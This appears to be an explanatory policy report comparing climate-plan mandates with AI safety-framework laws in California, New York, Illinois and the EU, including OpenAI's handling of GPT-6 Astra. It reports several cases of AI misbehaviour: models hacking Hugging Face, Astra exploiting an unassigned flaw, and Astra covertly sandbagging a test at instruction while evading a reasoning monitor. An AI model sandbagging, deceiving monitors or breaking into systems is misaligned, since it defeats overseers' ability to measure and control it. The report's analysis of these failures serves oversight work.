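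Food safety regulators struggled to enforce rules that required companies to write plans. The Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year, and on about half of its visits the production line to be inspected was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the planning rule took effect, most processors still had plans that violated it. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but they lacked the training to judge whether a plan was well designed. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need up to five more years to review all the plans. Coglianese and Lazer report these problems from the first years of the rules, and both agencies may have improved since. Even so, the authorities supervising Article 22 would have had a harder job, because their work would have covered many industries.

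### What disclosure laws have achieved

Britain has required companies listed on major stock exchanges to report their greenhouse gas emissions since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the companies this rule covers with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. It used emissions data from the EU's carbon market, which existed before the rule. Independent verifiers check these data, so companies could not produce the result just by reporting differently. After the rule began, the British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross profit margins.

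This is good evidence that publicity can influence conduct, even when regulators already have the figures. But Britain also began to tax the carbon in power stations' fuel in 2013, and researchers have to separate the effect of the tax from that of disclosure. The study covers industrial sites in the carbon market, but not, for example, a retailer's suppliers. The rule also concerned past emissions, which a company can work out by looking up how much gas it burned, whereas publishing a plan requires it to decide what to build.

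In the study of 2020 targets, companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure met their targets less often than companies in countries without it (57% against 71%) and more often let them disappear (34% against 22%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more scrutiny may prefer dropping a target quietly to being seen missing it. They also suggest that companies without a disclosure mandate may have claimed success on weaker grounds.

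These percentages do not show that disclosure laws cause companies to abandon targets. Countries with such laws differ from other countries in their industries, courts and press, and the researchers did not compare the same countries before and after a law. The British study is better designed to judge cause and effect, but it measured emissions, not whether companies kept their promises. Both results could be true, because a disclosure law might push companies to cut emissions somewhat and also make them more careful about which targets they keep mentioning.

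### The missing evidence on Article 22

Nobody knows what effect Article 22 would have had, because the EU repealed it before any company had to comply. So there are no supervisors' decisions, fines, or before-and-after emissions figures to study. Companies that wrote plans in anticipation of Article 22 also had other reasons to do so, including the CSRD and pressure from investors.

The American results are the closest substitute, but they concern plants that could often reduce pollution cheaply, whereas a steelmaker may be deciding whether to spend €2.5 billion on a direct reduction plant. The studies make it reasonable to expect that a duty to adopt a plan would have led companies to find and make some profitable cuts in the first few years. They give no reason to expect that this duty alone would have led to expensive cuts. Whether a duty to implement the plan would have done so depends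 on enforcement, which no European authority had a chance to attempt.

If the duty had applied, its size thresholds would have allowed a fairly good test of whether it worked. Researchers could have checked whether emissions diverged between companies with slightly more than 1,000 employees and those with slightly fewer, though they would have had to watch for companies that deliberately stayed below the threshold. A government could prepare for such a test by collecting the same data from companies on both sides of the threshold before the duty begins.

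## AI laws that already require a published safety plan

Article 22 never took effect, but a comparable duty for AI developers has applied in California since January 2026. New York and Illinois have enacted close copies, which take effect in 2027 and 2028. The EU's AI Act requires developers to control the risks of their most capable models, and a code of practice under the Act describes the kind of safety framework they should write. All four regimes cover some form of implementation as well as disclosure and adoption, but none requires a developer to achieve a stated level of safety.

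### California's SB 53

The main duties in SB 53 apply to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains such a model must report serious incidents and publish some basic facts when it releases the model, but it does not need a safety framework.

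California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This covers three of the four demands a law can make of a plan. The developer must disclose the framework ("publish"), adopt it ("write"), and implement it ("implement" and "comply with").

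The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover gradual harms such as job losses.

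The developer must describe how it approaches ten topics. Several concern the decision to release a model: the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the measures that then apply, the review before release or extensive internal use, and the role of outside assessors. Others cover the security of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the response to incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the possibility that it evades oversight. The rest cover how the framework draws on recognised standards, when the company will update it, and who makes sure that staff follow it.

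SB 53 leaves developers to set the thresholds and choose the measures, so they can describe their approach in specific or vague terms. One developer could promise to test whether each new model helps amateurs make pathogens, and to hold back any that does until specified safeguards are in place. Another could promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" if its own experts become concerned.

SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework every year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need anybody's approval, and no non-regression rule stops it from weakening the framework. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy in February 2026 to remove a pledge to pause development, and SB 53 permits this kind of change. The law also does not specify which version binds a developer that weakens its framework, releases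 a model the next day and publishes the change 30 days later.

California's rule on false statements is stricter than the English rule for climate plans. A developer may not make a materially misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance with its framework, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere but absurd belief would therefore not protect a developer, though it protects a director under English law.

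No official has to read the framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and regular summaries of the developer's assessments of risk from internal use. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, which include failing to publish a compliant framework and breaking a published one. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The original CSDDD would have required the maximum penalty to be at least 5% of revenue, which is $25 million for the same company.

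### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also removed a provision in the version the legislature passed in 2025 that barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That provision was the closest any of the state laws came to requiring developers to achieve a result.

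The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same ten topics as SB 53 but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. A court could decide that "in detail" adds nothing to the requirement, or that wording such as "consider appropriate safeguards" is too vague to meet it.

New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the Act, and developers have to pay for it. The office can make rules requiring developers to send it their frameworks or publish more information. It might use this power to specify how much detail a framework needs. The Act does not expressly let it reject a framework because the safeguards are too weak. A large developer must also file a statement with the office before it operates a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts,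 not safety.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Campaigners had wanted audits in the two earlier laws but failed to get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

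The safety framework requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is almost identical to California's. An auditor reviewing a developer's compliance must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

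For the hypothetical developer, an auditor could check whether staff ran the pathogen test before each release, what the result was, and whether the promised safeguards were working on the release date. This is an advance on California, where outsiders have no right to see those records. But the audit covers compliance with the law's framework section, which sets no standard for the test. A developer that faithfully followed an easy test could therefore receive a clean report.

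The auditor is also not fully independent. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general can request the report, but the developer may redact their copies too, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety.

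According to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, penalties in Illinois reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can enforce the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May, applied these penalties to developers that skipped the audit or broke their own framework.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

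The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, although the developer can try to persuade the Commission's AI Office otherwise. The Act sets no revenue threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

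The requirement to write a safety framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can try to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. A post on the AI Futures blog, written before enforcement began, predicted that the authorities would examine those companies closely. It reported that all the leading American developers except Meta had said they would follow the Code.

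A signatory's framework must cover more than the American laws require. The company must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It must write scenarios of how each could cause harm and estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk. It must also name the people responsible for managing the risks and give them adequate resources. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test each frontier model before release.

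The Code's most important difference from SB 53 is its requirement that frameworks, evaluations and risk estimates be "at least state-of-the-art". AI Futures takes this to mean, roughly, that a developer's practices must be as good as those of its peers. If one company designs a better pathogen test, the AI Office can expect the others to catch up. The standard therefore rises without new legislation, but only if some company improves. If the whole industry is careless in the same way, the AI Office has little basis for demanding better.

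Signatories commit to carrying out their frameworks, reassessing them at least once a year and recording how and why they change them. They must give the full framework to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or mitigate the risks. European officials may therefore know much more about a framework than the public does. In California, the public sees the framework, but no official has to assess it.

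The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and in serious cases keep the model off the European market. The fine is formally for breaching the Act, so a company's failure to follow the Code would not be enough on its own. AI Futures expects these powers to weaken if developers start keeping their best models for internal use, because a company that does not sell a model in Europe has less to lose there.

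| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan duty applies | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Over 10^25 operations, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
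| Required contents | Ten topics | The same ten, in detail | The same ten | Four named dangers, scenarios, evaluations, security, responsible staff |
| Who sets the standard | The developer | The developer, subject to any rules on detail | The developer | The developer, but at least state of the art |
| Must the developer follow its plan? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Changes to the plan | Publish with reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Record reasons, tell the AI Office, stay state of the art |
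| Who reviews it | Nobody routinely | A state office may request it | A private auditor, every year | The AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The state laws also cover companies based elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer. It cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

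### Binding plans with optional content

Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describes SB 53 as a requirement to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. If he is right, the law strictly requires companies to follow their plans but largely lets them choose the contents. Article 22, by contrast, set detailed requirements for a plan's contents but imposed only a duty of best efforts.

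The American duty to comply has no such qualification. A developer that promises outside testing before every release and then skips it once is in breach, even if its usual evaluator was busy. But a developer can in effect decide how strict its duty will be by adding the qualification itself. If it promises only to "make reasonable efforts" to arrange outside testing, it turns an obligation of result into an obligation of means.

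This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The company with the pathogen test can break its promise, but it is hard to see how the competitor that will "consider appropriate safeguards" could break its own. Coglianese and Lazer worried that companies could avoid binding commitments by having no plan. The state laws prevent this by also requiring large developers to adopt a framework, but a developer can still avoid binding commitments by writing one that commits it to nothing.

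This design is defensible because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best. A legislature that wrote specific ones into a statute might choose badly and take years to correct the mistake. Companies had already published frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made it costly to ignore them. It also made the frameworks public in a form that competitors, journalists and later legislators could compare.

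Johnston's description is slightly unfair even to California's law. The attorney general can penalise a developer for failing to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework that left out two of the ten topics would not be compliant. A bold attorney general could also argue that a page of generalities does not describe an approach. The Paris court did something similar when it interpreted the French vigilance law, but that law requires "reasonable" and "appropriate" measures. SB 53 has no equivalent wording that a court could apply to the measures themselves.

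The description therefore fits California and Illinois well, and it fits New York unless the new office makes demanding rules. It does not fit the EU, where an official can tell a developer that its framework has fallen behind the industry. The developer still proposes its own line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, however.

### Alleged breaches and first investigations

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might enable significant cyber harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the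 model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards are supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement.

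The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its new model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable model already led the world's rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

The dispute is over how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote about a property it measures itself. SB 53 does not say how a court should resolve an ambiguity in a framework. In contract law, judges often interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it, and the same approach here would give developers a reason to write clearly. If courts instead accept any plausible interpretation the developer offers, developers can use vague wording as a defence. The clarification might also be a material change to the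 framework, since it removes a safeguard from some models, and the law requires a published justification for material changes.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the allegation remains unproven. If it is correct, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, though a court might find several violations. The public dispute probably mattered more to OpenAI than the possible fine, and it could happen only because the framework was public and binding.

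A more serious event followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report. He said he was watching the wider industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that does not include SB 53. Bonta also has authority over OpenAI through a binding agreement from the company's 2025 restructuring, which requires an internal committee to review each model's safety.

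SB 53 may not require a developer to report that its AI system broke into another company's computers, because the break-in may not count as a "critical safety incident". Three of the definition's four categories require death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The developer might still have broken its own framework, depending on what it had chosen to promise.

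In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought that stricter rules might also help the company by hindering its competitors. OpenAI may sincerely want a stronger law, and it may also want that advantage, but neither motive shows whether a stricter law would be good.

In August 2026, the Commission made its first requests for information under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Such a request can require a developer to produce documents, but it is not a finding of wrongdoing.

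### Federal pre-emption

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state regulation of AI, the National Law Review reports. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the threat to these laws comes from judges or Congress.

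When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The administration has set up a regime for frontier models by executive order, but Crowell & Moring describe it as voluntary. Without a federal statute, Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three state laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the laws impose closely matching framework duties but differ on audits, reporting deadlines and the powers of officials.

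A federal law could keep, strengthen or remove the duty to publish a safety plan. The Illinois act provides for the first two possibilities by letting a developer comply through designated federal rules, if those rules require audits at least as strict as the act's own.

### The quality of safety frameworks

If developers choose the content of their plans, the effect of these laws depends heavily on what companies have written. The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations and their reasoning.

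The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
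| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks, because they concentrated on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Plans for a model that escapes control often only described research the company hoped to do. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit.

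Stelling and colleagues also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. They conclude that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. That is a serious weakness in a document that a state attorney general is supposed to enforce. They add that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under SB 53.

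These percentages need some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also the lead author of the model framework that supplied the criteria, so SaferAI was measuring companies against its own idea of good practice. The researchers accept that a young industry will score badly on standards from nuclear power. They also assessed only whether the document contained a commitment, not how good it was or whether the company acted on it. A company may do much more than it promises, and SB 53 has made this more likely by penalizing broken promises, so scores could fall while safety improves.

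The scores also date from 2025, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also compares companies, but its 33 indicators in six areas cover much of their conduct besides their frameworks. A change in grades would therefore not show whether the plans had improved.

The peer ceiling is the most useful result for a regulator because it includes only practices that at least one AI developer has already committed to, so it does not depend on what aviation or nuclear power can do. If the AI Office interpreted "state-of-the-art" as the best practice in the industry for each criterion, a typical company would have to triple its score. A framework scoring 18% might pass if the office took the phrase to mean keeping up with the average competitor.

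## Emissions paths compared with capability triggers

Even a well-written safety framework is harder to check than a climate plan, because the two documents contain different kinds of promise. A climate plan usually contains a trajectory target, which commits the company to bring a measured quantity to stated levels by stated dates. In its strictest form, it sets a ceiling for each year:

E(t) ≤ L(t) for every year t

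where E(t) is what the company emits in year t and L(t) is the ceiling for that year.

A safety framework usually contains conditional commitments. If a test shows that a model's capability is at or above a threshold, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before it takes the next step:

if C(m) ≥ θ, then S must be in place before the next step

where C(m) is the measured capability of model m, θ is the threshold and S is the set of safeguards. The next step may be further training, use inside the company or release. As long as C(m) stays below θ, the developer cannot breach this commitment, whatever safeguards it has.

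### A ceiling for every year

The hypothetical steelmaker promised a 35% cut in emissions by 2030. A reviewer also needs annual levels to check its progress every year. The simplest path is a straight line from 9.36 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024 to 6.08 million in 2030, which lowers the ceiling by about 0.55 million tonnes a year. The table compares this path with the company's planned emissions, assuming that each new plant runs from January of the year it opens.

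| Year | Straight-line ceiling (million tonnes) | Planned emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8.81 | 9.36 |
| 2026 | 8.27 | 9.36 |
| 2027 | 7.72 | 9.36 |
| 2028 | 7.18 | 7.71 |
| 2029 | 6.63 | 5.97 |
| 2030 | 6.08 | 5.97 |

The company would exceed the ceiling four years running and still meet its 2030 target, because its emissions fall only when a plant opens. Over the six years it would emit about 3 million tonnes more than a straight-line path would allow. The excess matters because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere. A regulator could require the straight-line path, or accept a stepped path that stays at 9.36 million tonnes until 2027 and falls as the plants open.

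A reviewer can check either path every year. In early 2027, the reviewer can calculate the previous year's emissions from fuel and electricity records and compare them with the ceiling. Under the stepped path, this comparison is not very informative before 2028, but the reviewer can also ask whether the company has ordered its first arc furnace. If emissions in 2028 are still 9.36 million tonnes, outsiders will know two years before the deadline that the plan has slipped.

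### A safeguard that depends on a test

Suppose a developer worries that its models could help people make biological weapons. For each new model, it recruits 100 people with no training in biology and gives them laboratory tasks that resemble making a dangerous pathogen but use a harmless one. Half can use the model, and the other half have only textbooks and a search engine. The developer commits not to release any model that raises the success rate by 20 percentage points or more until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get dangerous help from it and failed.

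| Model | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Difference | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 2 points | None |
| 2027 | 3 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 12 points | None |
| 2028 | 3 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 24 points | Before release |

In 2026 and 2027, a reviewer can check that the developer ran the test and counted the results correctly. There may be nothing else to check, because the developer does not yet need any safeguards. A company that has spent two years building safeguards and a company that has done nothing both comply. The difference becomes visible in 2028, when each has a finished model and customers waiting for it.

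The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written by someone who helped develop the idea, gives a good reason to accept conditional commitments, arguing that they suit people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect these capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think they are decades away have to accept little more than the cost of testing. A developer whose models are harmless doesn't pay for protections it doesn't need.

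### From responsible scaling to current frameworks

The research group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, originated the idea in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines this as a policy that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR thought widespread adoption would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough.

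Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with inspiring it. The policy grouped models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

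OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The framework rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. According to the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk was medium or below after safeguards, and develop it further only if the risk was high or below. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in 2024, named dangerous capability levels but let the company decide case by case which safeguards each level required. By September 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would write similar frameworks.

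Developers have since revised these documents several times. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, kept only two levels. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it is released, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions, and in April 2026 it added a new type of capability level in some fields. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. That May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of those practices.

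### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

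On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it could act through software tools.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It disclosed that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and a significant number of other tasks were waiting for better security. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the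 monitored models.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected organisations, and paying users were due to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

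The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company tightened its controls 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion about Astra, and accepted delays as a result. But one of those delays, a two-week pause, followed the July incident in which other OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have paused after that even without a framework.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule to halt development. On 18 August some training of Astra was continuing under the new controls. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical, and that the new controls were in any case the standard the rule called for. An outsider cannot easily test that answer, because the 2025 framework has no Critical standard to compare the controls with.

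OpenAI also said in that framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. In mid-August it was still promising a revision. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) cited the April 2025 version when it reported on a second model at the same level. OpenAI released Terra to most of its paying users with the protections built for Astra, at half the price of the previous Terra model. It gave copying invoice details into accounting software as an example of a use for Terra.

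### When tests cannot settle the question

The biology test above may be too imprecise to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold of 20 percentage points. The 2027 model's measured effect was 12 points, but with only 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 25 points. The true effect could therefore be nothing or could be above the threshold. The developer would need about four times as many volunteers to halve that range.

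Experiments of this kind are also slow and expensive. According to the Carnegie Endowment, developers more often use simpler tests, such as biology questions, which a model can answer more easily than it can help someone make a weapon. A low score is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is, so these tests become less useful as models improve.

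OpenAI had this problem with Astra, which scored 100% on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have seen the flaws in training, which could have inflated its score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in through another it remembered. OpenAI had already retired its tests for the High level because recent models did too well on them.

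The company therefore also relied on expert assessments, in which specialists supervised the model without giving it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used web browser after 29 hours, though that version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to many hardened systems, so another developer could have concluded from this evidence that Astra fell short of it. OpenAI's framework leaves such decisions to "holistic judgment".

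A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal this from a system that monitored its reasoning. The system caught fewer than 11% of the answers Astra deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. The experiment weakens any claim that a low score proves a model safe, though it does not show that Astra would underperform deliberately without instructions.

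Developers can deal with much of this uncertainty by leaving a margin, which the Carnegie Endowment calls a "buffer", and acting before a test is conclusive. If the developer in the example had set a 10-point buffer, it would have had to add safeguards for the 2027 model. OpenAI's announcement that it could not rule out the Critical level worked in a similar way. A law could go further and require safeguards unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold. This would delay some harmless models, but an inconclusive test would then hold up the developer instead of putting the public at risk.

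### When developers rewrite their own conditions

A developer that writes its own threshold can also change it. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as one of its main risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a category that it would study but track less closely.

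The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it confirms that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. They also found revisions that appeared to weaken commitments without clear justification.

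The LessWrong essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes this complaint further. It describes a hypothetical 2020 commitment to pause development if AI systems showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that they have now met this condition, or nearly met it. Nobody made that commitment, so no company broke it, and a condition written in 2020 might have been a poor one. But people get used to capabilities that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write conditions early and make them hard to change.

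Developers can fairly reply that the science is young and its methods need to be correctable, and that freezing the 2023 thresholds would have preserved some bad tests. OpenAI published a list of its changes and the reasons for them. It also kept the wording of the Critical threshold when Astra approached it, although relaxing it would have made the release easier.

Companies can weaken climate plans too, as the steelmaker does when it lowers its target from 35% to 17%. Anyone can see that the new target is lower, but it may take an expert to judge whether a new description of a cyberattack is weaker than the old one. A non-regression rule could reduce the problem by fixing the thresholds for each model when its training begins. The developer could then improve its framework for later models without relaxing the thresholds for a model that was about to fail them.

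### When the safeguards are not ready

Even with a clear test and a fixed threshold, a developer may reach the threshold before it has the protections it promised. According to the Carnegie Endowment, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing nearly everything is an unsolved problem, and there is no guarantee of when it will be solved. A developer without the promised protections must either hold back a valuable product for an unknown period or decide that its existing protections are good enough.

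Vague standards make the second choice easier. An online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that even for the High level it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough. For the Critical level, OpenAI's framework had not specified a standard. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The remaining 8.5% does not measure how often attacks would succeed, because other safeguards can stop an attacker when the model does not refuse. But outsiders had no published figure for judging whether 91.5% was enough.

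OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, even though monitoring was one of the safeguards for Astra's release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation about the safeguards, and the company's leaders decided they were sufficient. The public received a summary of the report the leaders relied on.

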